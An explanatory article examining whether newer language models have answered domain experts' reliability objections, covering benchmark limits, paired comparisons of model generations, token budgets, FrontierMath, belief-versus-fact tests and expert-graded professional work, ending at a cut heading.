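# Do newer language models answer domain experts' objections about reliability?

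## What experts object to and the claim that newer models have answered it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns language and most of its factual knowledge, and then adjust it with human feedback until it follows instructions and answers questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors use them to write up notes and think through diagnoses, lawyers to review contracts, and scientists to summarise papers and write code. Many of these experts complain that they cannot depend on the results because the models invent facts, answer the same question differently on different days, miss nuance, and give no warning when they are wrong. A common reply is that these complaints apply to older models and that newer ones have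 fixed the problems.

A *model generation* is a major release in a developer's series of models, such as GPT-4, which followed GPT-3.5. New models come out quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 5 August 2025 and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 September, about eight weeks later. A product's name alone doesn't identify which version or setting someone used. Developers sell large and small versions side by side, and many recent models have a reasoning setting, which makes the model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

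A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It lets researchers compare models on identical questions, but it covers only the tasks somebody chose to include, and it becomes less informative as models improve. Models now score close to the maximum on several medical licensing exams, and *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* points out that such scores no longer separate the leading models or reveal much about wider medical competence.

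A benchmark score is an average that measures *capability*, or what a model can do. *Reliability* is how far a user can depend on the model's behaviour, including whether it is consistent, withstands small changes in the task, signals its likely failures and keeps its errors limited. Suppose two models are equally capable, each getting 90 tasks out of 100 right. One fails on the same ten every time, all of them about drug doses for children. The other fails on a different ten at each attempt. A hospital could use the first for everything except children's doses, but with the second somebody would have to check all hundred answers.

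### Six kinds of objection

Many people who use language models worry that they are unreliable. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7 per cent raised concerns about unreliability, compared with 22.3 per cent for jobs and the economy. The unreliability category included invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the result as evidence that the worry is common. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed described running into unreliability first-hand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefit to their decisions.

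The survey has obvious limits. The respondents were active users who chose to take part, most people named more than one concern, and Claude itself sorted the answers into categories. A count of worries is also no measure of how often a model errs. The survey does weaken the idea that the complaint comes only from old academic papers, since 79 per cent of those who described unreliability as a harm to decision-making had met it themselves. (A bad experience from 2023 would count here as much as one from the week before.)

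"Unreliable" covers several different complaints, however, and evidence that disposes of one can leave another untouched.

| Objection | What it looks like | Evidence that would answer it | Could a better model supply that evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error and invention | A brief cites a court case that does not exist | Experts check every claim and source in a sample of ordinary work and find fewer errors than in comparable human work | Yes |
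| Inconsistency | Two runs on the same report give opposite advice | The result stays the same over many repeats and rewordings | Yes, though a higher average score would not show it |
| No warning of failure | A wrong dose comes in the same confident tone as a right one | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right, and it declines when it lacks support | Yes, if the developer trains for it |
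| Severe rare errors | One summary in a thousand leaves out an allergy | Thousands of trials graded by harm, or long incident records from real use | Partly: it may err less, but only a large volume of testing can show that |
| Missed context or nuance | Advice ignores the one fact that changes the case | Matched cases that differ in a single decisive detail | Partly: it cannot use facts that nobody gave it |
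| Lack of accountability | Bad advice harms a client and nobody answers for it | Laws, contracts and professional rules that name who is responsible | No |

Rare, severe errors are hard to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error happens less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. Few expert evaluations come near that size, and a run of 200 good answers does little to answer the objection that a model may still make such errors.

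Accountability is a different kind of objection, one that no new release can resolve. A model has no licence that a regulator could withdraw, and it carries no insurance. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case over invented citations, the judge penalised the lawyers and their firm. The duty would still have rested with the people who signed if the software had been far more accurate. Among the users Anthropic interviewed, 14.7 per cent raised concerns about governance, a category that includes unclear liability.

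### The claim in its strongest form

The claim that newer models have answered the experts is more than a boast by enthusiasts. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. The published evidence against language models concerns models that developers have since replaced.
2. The replacements are better.
3. They are better at the particular thing the expert objected to, and by enough to matter for the work in question.
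4. So the objection no longer holds.

Strong evidence shows that published studies lag behind the technology. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Where a title or abstract named a model, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the publication of the study. The mean rose from about four months to about eighteen. The most rigorous studies covered the oldest models, with a median model age at publication of 21 months in randomised trials, compared with three months in preprints (papers released before peer review).

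Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that studies lag behind current models mainly because researchers choose old models when they could choose newer ones, not because research is slow. In the sample, 62 per cent of randomised trials examined a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, against 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies that named a family still in development, trials lagged no more than other work, though only 22 trials fell into that group. The method may overstate the lag because it treats "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as a single family, and a paper whose abstract names only ChatGPT may well have used something later. Half the randomised trials did not give enough detail to identify the version.

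In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked beyond medicine at 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields including law, education and coding. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time of testing. By comparison, about 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure relies on estimated test dates because most papers don't give one. In the 746 papers that state a date and have a scored model, the gap was 3.52 points. The gap reflects the choice of model as well as its age, since many researchers test a small, cheap version when a stronger model from the same family is available.

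The wording of papers makes this worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. Guidelines and newspapers can then present a result for one small model, tested without tools or a reasoning setting, as a fact about what AI cannot do. The claim that newer models have answered the objection is a strong reply to such studies, and an expert who cites one should be able to name the model it tested. Some researchers acknowledge the problem of outdated models. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* lists publication delay among its limitations because the versions it tested dated from late 2023.

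People who claim that newer models have answered experts' objections seldom mention that favourable findings also go out of date. The favourable 2026 study in *Science* of OpenAI's o1, for example, concerns a model from 2024. Anyone who dismisses studies because they tested older models would have to dismiss this one too.

The argument is weakest at step 3. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", though they did not rerun any of the old studies and cannot say how many results would change. One valid argument does link capability to reliability. A model that never erred would also be perfectly consistent and could safely be certain of every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current models are far from that point and that two equally accurate models that still make errors can fail in quite different ways. They measured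 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability.

Newer models are usually better on average, but release date is a poor guide to choosing any single model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* grouped models by release period and found that later groups generally scored higher. Scores varied so widely within each group, however, that the paper advises hospitals to freeze the version they use and test again before any upgrade. The same seems right for experts' objections in general: if the evidence comes from an old study, that is a good reason to retest with a current model, and anyone who says the objection no longer holds should be able to show the results.

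### Turning "it cannot handle nuance" into a test

If a hospital consultant says that a language model cannot handle nuance, no result could refute the claim as it stands. Any failure would confirm it, and the consultant could dismiss any success by saying that the case wasn't subtle.

The remedy is to decide beforehand which kind of nuance to test. If the consultant means that the model misses a single detail that should change its advice, specialists could write 100 pairs of short case notes that differ only in one such detail. For example, one note might describe a woman who has hit her head and takes a blood thinner, and the other the same woman without the drug. They would also need 100 pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether she came by bus or by taxi, because otherwise a model that changed its advice after every alteration would appear to catch the important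 details.

The next step is to specify the model, including the exact release, the date, whether reasoning was on, what tools it had, and what instructions it received. Other specialists, who did not write the cases, then answer the same pairs, and their rate of missed details becomes the standard. The complaint is now a claim that a result could show to be false: "On these pairs, this release misses the decisive detail more often than specialists do, or changes its advice more often when nothing relevant has changed."

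The comparison might also be inconclusive. If the model misses 5 pairs in 100, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so if specialists missed 4, the comparison would need more cases to show which is more reliable. Each pair also needs several runs, because the model could get it right once by luck.

Computer scientists have run a similar test on a simpler kind of nuance. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) starts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and adds subtly altered versions of each prompt. A model passes only if it succeeds on all ten versions. Newer models tended to do better. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed 57.1 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B, its successor of the same size, passed 71.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5, the most reliable model tested,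 still scored 18.3 per cent lower on the ten-version measure than on the ordinary benchmark.

That last number looks worse than it is, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one, even if none of them is tricky. A model that follows 98 per cent of instructions, with its failures falling at random, would pass all ten only about 82 per cent of the time. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 fails one instruction in five, but somebody who relies on it for many similar requests should expect some to go wrong. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, so this test also needs repeating.

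A good result on the case notes would refute the consultant's claim about details in the text. It would not answer a different complaint, that the model lacks context that comes from meeting the patient, such as the fact that she plays down her symptoms. That problem can be fixed mostly by people giving the model the missing context.

### How each side's record looks

AI experts have a record of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a set of competitive programming problems that medallists from international contests helped to analyse. At its release, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external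 tools. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarterly set.

That forecast was clearly wrong, but the score is a shakier measure of ability. A commenter on the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so one problem more or less moves the score by almost seven points. The commenter adds that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. Still, FRI had earlier found that domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

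It is less clear how much this should trouble a doctor or a lawyer. The panel in the 2025 survey predicted a future score in programming. A cardiologist who says that a model got her patient's drugs wrong last week is reporting an observation, and the forecasters' errors do not make it less accurate. Those errors do give reason to doubt any prediction she makes that models will never get it right.

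The sceptics' best-known evidence is a paper published in *Nature* in September 2024, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM series. The models came out between 2020 and 2023 and included two versions of GPT-4. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule, each in 15 phrasings. People rated how hard the items were so that the researchers could see whether the models failed where a person would expect.

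The researchers sorted every answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model declined or gave no real answer. The larger and more heavily adjusted models gave more correct answers and were more consistent when questions were reworded. But most of the improvement came on harder items, and in almost every area the models were still not dependable on easy ones. Avoidant answers became less common, almost disappearing in GPT-4, and incorrect answers replaced many of them.

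A model can become more accurate and also riskier, because it may give wrong answers to questions it would once have avoided. In an invented example, an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Of the questions each model doesn't get right, the old one answers 33 per cent wrongly (20 out of 60) and the new one 88 per cent (35 out of 40). Zhou and colleagues tracked this ratio and found that it rose with scale.

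In a further experiment, people judged the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones as right. There was something like a safe zone only for easy additions and a range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Most participants were not specialists, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a radiologist would miss errors in radiology.

The paper is open to the objection that its models are long superseded, and Zhou and colleagues themselves warned that models with tools or sophisticated reasoning might behave differently. In a companion document, they gathered dozens of examples of the same faults in four later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they call the examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures cannot show how often the models fail. The finding about avoidance is therefore well established for models from 2020 to 2023 but needs to be tested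 again on current ones.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for a friendlier manner and found that the training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 on medical questions. A developer could therefore release a friendlier model that gets more facts wrong. Findings on reasoning are mixed. *Think Again!* (2025) put each question to a model five times and found that larger models answered more consistently, but extra reasoning made answers less consistent. Its questions concerned opinions and preferences, so the result may not hold for factual questions. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on practical tasks and found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. Recent models were also noticeably better at matching their confidence to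 their success rate, but their results still varied from run to run nearly as much as those of older models.

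## Comparing an older and a newer model on the same tasks

Finding out whether a newer model has fixed a problem an expert raised requires giving the old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a new model can do better on average and still fail at tasks the old one did well.

### Keeping the conditions equal

A law firm that used a model last year to find the renewal dates in contracts may want to know whether the model's successor does it better. To find out, the firm needs a set of contracts for which its lawyers have already agreed on the correct renewal dates. Both models should get the same contracts, instructions, tools (such as web search) and computing budget. Testers usually measure that budget in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each model should do every contract several times, because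 its answers vary between runs.

The firm should also rerun the old model instead of relying on someone else's published score. Epoch AI and OpenAI got different results for OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computation, a different selection of problems, or a more powerful *scaffold* (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps).

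Tools alone can make a large difference. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in the comparison solved. It was also the only model with web search, so the result doesn't show that the underlying model was better at maths.

A model can get the same score twice by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run, including two that it missed in the other. Epoch used different software for the two runs, so the difference may not be entirely due to chance.

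### Counting fixes and regressions

Suppose the law firm tests both models on 200 contracts. (The numbers are invented.) The old model gets 60 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, so accuracy has risen from 70 to 80 per cent. Matching the results contract by contract gives a fuller picture:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 25 | 60 |
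| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The new model fixed 35 of the old model's failures. It also got 15 contracts wrong that the old model got right, which are called *regressions*.

The firm might wonder whether the improvement is just luck. The 150 contracts on which both models succeeded or both failed say nothing about which is better, so the evidence lies in the 50 on which they differ. If the models were equally good, those 50 should split roughly evenly into fixes and regressions. *McNemar's test*, a standard statistical test for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

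chi-squared = (fixes − regressions)² ÷ (fixes + regressions) = (35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 400 ÷ 50 = 8

Two equally good models would produce a value of 8 or more only about once in 200 such tests, so the firm can be fairly confident that the new model is better overall. Pairing makes the test more sensitive here. If the firm had given each model a different set of 200 contracts and got the same totals, chi-squared would have been only about 5.3, which equally good models would reach about once in 50 tests. The calculation assumes that the contracts are independent. If 80 of them came from one template, the firm would have less evidence than it appears to have.

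The firm cannot use McNemar's test to determine whether switching is safe. A paralegal who has used the old model for a year might know exactly which 60 kinds of contract it gets wrong. If she checks those by hand and trusts the other 140, no errors get past her. If she keeps the same habits after the switch, she will catch the 25 errors that both models make but miss the 15 regressions, because they are all in contracts she doesn't check. The new model makes 40 errors instead of 60, but the number that reach a client rises from 0 to 15. She also gets little benefit from the 35 fixes, because she is still checking those contracts.

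Real users don't know a model's weaknesses that precisely, so the harm would usually be smaller, and they would learn the new model's weaknesses in time. But they can only learn them by finding its mistakes, so the firm should give them the list of regressions before they start.

Some apparent regressions are only noise. If a model gets each contract right 80 per cent of the time and fails at random, and the firm runs it twice on 200 contracts, about 32 will go from right to wrong and another 32 from wrong to right, although the model hasn't changed. Repeated runs help to distinguish noise from real regressions. A contract that the old model got right in all five runs and the new one got wrong in all five is almost certainly a real regression, but a fall from three correct runs to two could easily be chance. The firm should still count 200 contracts run five times as 200 contracts, not 1,000.

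### Three generations under the same conditions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all six used the same scaffold, prompts and budgets on five main benchmarks.

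Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported after each answer whether it was right or, on the health benchmark, gave a score. In the other, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

The researchers split progress into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which rules out a single lucky success.
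- **Efficiency** is how few tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

A model's average score could rise because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks more reliably, or both. An expert who uses a model only for 60 tasks it can already solve gains nothing if it starts solving 10 others, but she gains a lot if it goes from solving those 60 in three attempts out of five to solving them every time. McFadyen and colleagues use "reliability" narrowly, to mean something close to consistency of success. It doesn't cover whether the model warns of a likely failure or how bad its errors are.

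For this analysis, the researchers added 71 cybersecurity tasks from earlier tests, for a total of six benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on five and were more efficient on four. The table shows the average number of points that models gained on each of the five main benchmarks when the researchers raised the budget above its usual range. The new budget was at least ten times as large for FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but less than twice as large for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where testers already allow millions of tokens.

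| Benchmark | Tasks | Type of work | Gain from a larger budget | Were newer models more reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 1.3 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Changes to real software | 0.3 | Yes |
| FrontierMath | 12 | Very hard maths | 11.7 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Expert questions in many subjects | 11.9 | Yes |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | Conversations about health | 0.3 | No clear change |

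This is good evidence that newer models address some of the complaints about inconsistency, at least for programming and maths. They solve a few more hard problems, and they also succeed more often on problems within their reach. On three of the benchmarks, reliability gains were larger on harder tasks.

The results were less encouraging in medicine, where newer models could solve more of the HealthBench tasks but were not clearly more consistent on them. Solving a task also required only a fairly modest score. HealthBench gives partial credit for meeting criteria that physicians wrote, and the researchers counted any score above 0.38 out of 1 as a success because that was the median. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, graded the responses.

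The researchers' scoring method also makes the models look better. They counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor who asks a question once gets only one answer, so she doesn't benefit from a model being right in one of several tries.

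### How a fixed budget can hide progress

A model working through a hard problem may try an approach that fails, then try another, and each attempt uses tokens. If the test has a token limit, the model has to stop when it reaches it, and the tester marks the problem as failed even if the model was close to solving it.

A low token limit can reduce a newer model's score more than an older model's if the newer model makes better use of extra tokens. Suppose an older model solves 30 out of 100 problems within a million tokens and gains nothing from having more. Its successor solves 35 within a million tokens and 60 within ten million. The improvement is 5 points with a limit of one million tokens and 30 points with a limit of ten million.

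McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones as their budgets increased. The comparison used only 12 problems, so one or two of them could have produced much of the difference. The researchers recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range to show where each model stops improving.

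A larger token budget does not improve every poor result. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and going up to 10 million added only 0.3 points. This study therefore does not support dismissing a weak medical result because the model needed longer to think, although a different scaffold might change that. Results at a budget a hospital would never pay for are also of little interest to it, so it should test at the budget it intends to use, and perhaps at a larger one to see what it is missing.

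On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points when it got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. Programmers can often give a model that kind of feedback by running its code, but solicitors usually have no quick way to tell it that its advice was wrong.

### From 6 per cent to 98 per cent in mathematics

The largest improvement is on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems that can take a mathematician weeks. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model in July 2025 solved three of 48 problems, or 6.3 per cent. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 per cent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of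 98 per cent for its new model, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch now keeps private (97.6 per cent).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the revision generally raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same.

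However, the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems, that leaves at least 29 of the original 48, and three successes out of 29 is only about 10 per cent. The cleanest comparison would use old models' scores on the corrected set, which Epoch has been adding for some notable models.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions, so its models may have learned the answers. If they had, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had withheld, although the difference was not statistically significant. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

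So the 2025 objection that language models couldn't do mathematics at this level is now largely out of date. The success is weaker evidence about professional judgement, because grading FrontierMath doesn't require anyone to decide whether an answer is sensible, tactful or suitable for a particular client. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and another program checks the result. A right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero.

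Developers can also improve models more easily on work with checkable answers, because a program can mark huge numbers of practice answers during training. A program can't do this for advice on whether a client should accept a settlement, where two experienced lawyers might disagree. A model might have improved just as much at that kind of advice, but the FrontierMath score doesn't measure that. The benchmark was revised because two-fifths of its problems had errors, even though professional mathematicians had written and vetted them. A hospital or law firm should therefore check its own answer key carefully before blaming a model.

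Even within mathematics, a near-perfect score on one test does not guarantee a similar score on another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems chosen from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent, which is remarkable for questions that mathematicians had left open but far below 98 per cent.

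### A new flagship that lost ground on office work

Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on at least one broad test of professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored it about 45 *Elo* points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark the company adapted from OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations.

Elo ratings, which began in chess, turn the results of head-to-head contests into a single scale. On the usual version of the scale, the chance that the higher-rated side wins depends only on the difference in points:

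chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−45/400)) ≈ 0.56

The older model's work would therefore win about 56 comparisons out of 100, counting a tie as half a win. This difference is small enough that someone who tried both models on ten tasks would probably not notice it.

Astra may have done slightly worse because it did less work. It took an average of 24 turns per task (a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result), compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two leading Claude models. Astra stopped sooner than Sol even though both OpenAI models were on their maximum effort setting. If stopping early is the cause, instructions to keep checking might make up the difference, although Artificial Analysis doesn't report an experiment that tests this. Either way, the work is slightly worse for a user who relies on the ordinary settings.

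In the same set of tests, Astra did much better than Sol on one of the experts' main complaints. On a benchmark of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate was 51 per cent, down from Sol's 92 per cent, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. The hallucination rate, like the ratio Zhou and colleagues tracked, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so Astra still answers about half of those questions wrongly.

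Other results were mixed. On long projects with thousands of source files, Astra gained about 90 Elo points overall and its analysis improved, but the presentation of its work got worse. Its score rose from 37 to 56 per cent on one programming benchmark and fell from 72 to 68 per cent on another. Researchers who want fewer invented facts have a good reason to switch to Astra, but consultants who mainly want polished documents should test it first.

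### Engineering requirements and uneven progress

Progress can also be uneven over several releases. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on engineering requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. The main set had 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on a list of faults, such as ambiguous wording or missing information. The study's percentages imply that the list had about 30 faults. Each model then reviewed the set 100 times.

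| OpenAI model | Released | Faults found (median) | False alarms (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |

All the later models were far better than GPT-4o at finding faults, but none matched GPT-5. The same was true on a second set of 20 requirements written by students, where GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the faults and GPT-5.5 found 53 per cent.

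Shefa and colleagues also describe progress among Anthropic's models as uneven, partly because they mix two product lines, Opus and Sonnet. On the main set, the Opus models improved with every release tested, from 3 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 10 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 33 per cent for Opus 4.7. (The abstract gives 47 per cent for the best Anthropic model, but the detailed results give 33.) A buyer who reads that "newer models are not always better" should therefore check which models the writer compared.

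The repeated runs were useful because a single run of each model could have put GPT-5.5 ahead. GPT-5 found from 20 to 63 per cent of the faults, depending on the run, and GPT-5.5 found from 13 to 63 per cent. But even 100 runs cannot make up for having only 13 requirements. The gap between the two models' medians is about five faults, and another set of requirements might produce a different gap. The study also used the developers' default settings in many cases, so if a developer changed how much a model reasons by default, the change would appear in the results as a difference in ability.

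The detailed results for Opus 4.7 fit the contrast between checkable answers and judgement. It found about half of the ambiguous wording, which a careful reader can often see in the text, but none of the unnecessary requirements in any of its 100 runs. To see that a requirement is unnecessary, a reviewer has to understand what the system is for and what the engineers could do without. The models had a project description but no worked examples, so better instructions might help.

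### Facts and beliefs

A single benchmark can show that a newer generation of models has fixed one problem and barely improved on another. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, which tests whether models can tell facts from beliefs. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes even if X is false. A psychiatrist, for example, may need a model to record a patient's false belief accurately rather than correct it.

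The final version of the study, published in November 2025, covered 24 models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all later models count as newer. The table combines average accuracies from Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) and the published article of the same name.

| Task | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a true statement | 84.8% | 91.1% |
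| Recognising a false statement | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Acknowledging someone else's false belief | 79% | 95% |
| Acknowledging the user's own false belief | 52.5% | 62.6% |

Newer models made less than a third as many errors on false statements as older ones. They were also much better at handling what a third person believes. But when users described their own false beliefs, the newer models still failed more than a third of the time, often because they corrected the user instead of answering the question. One reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, scored over 90 per cent on true beliefs but only 14.4 per cent on false ones.

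The "newer" models in that study are now old. In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person part of the test on ten models, including four from the recent Qwen 3.5 family (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*). The weakness remained, but its size depended on the wording. With "I believe", the models were 28 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were more accurate on false claims.

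Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check whether the claim was true. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. With an instruction to check the claim, accuracy was 37.2 per cent. The models could usually do the task, but they tended to judge whether the claim was true instead. A psychiatrist could fix much of the problem with a one-sentence instruction, though about one answer in five would still be wrong.

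All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most were fairly small. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, so their results don't show whether the newest versions of ChatGPT or Claude have the same weakness. The results do show a problem with giving two generations identical prompts, which is that a single wording may suit one model better than the other. Repeating the comparison with several wordings would help to rule this out before concluding that either model is better.

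## Grading work that has no single right answer

Much professional work, such as advising a client on a settlement, has no answer key, so testers have to ask experts to judge it. The score then depends on who sets the tasks, who produces the human work used for comparison, and how the graders decide.

### Setting the tasks and marking the answers

Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether a model can write advice letters to tenants facing eviction. Its solicitors could take the tasks from their own files, which would make the test realistic. But they would probably choose cases that can be understood from the file alone and leave out those that depended on a phone call.

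The charity also needs letters written by people for comparison. The result will depend on who writes them and how long they spend, because the same model might do worse than a senior solicitor who took an afternoon but better than a trainee who took ten minutes.

In a *blind comparison*, graders see two letters without knowing who wrote them and choose the better one. They don't need to agree beforehand on what a good letter contains. But the comparison only shows which letter graders prefer, and that letter could still be bad enough to lose the tenant her home.

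The alternative is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as "gives the date by which the tenant must reply to the court". A rubric shows what is wrong with a letter and lets the charity set a pass mark. But a letter gets no credit for a good point that the rubric's writer didn't think of, and it can meet every criterion and still recommend the wrong thing.

### Office work from 44 occupations

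*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known test of professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, accountants and film editors. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling members' reservations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

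The published results come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Graders from each task's occupation compared two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

In September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged 47.6 per cent of its work to be at least as good as the professional's, a share called the *win-or-tie rate*. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 39.0 per cent for GPT-5, released 15 months later. The *GDPval* poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reported about 74 per cent for the top model and above 50 per cent for several others.

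These results are among the strongest evidence that newer models have answered experts' objections. The tasks are long, people in the same line of work did the grading, and the improvement is large. OpenAI's role is a reason for some caution, though the first results put a competitor's model on top. The company chose the occupations and used its own models to help screen the tasks. It also published the 220 tasks, so developers could have tuned later models to them. (GDPval-AA, on which GPT-6 Astra lost ground to its predecessor, is another company's adaptation and uses a different scale.)

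The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their frequent dashes. Grok's responses also occasionally included its name.

### What a win-or-tie rate hides

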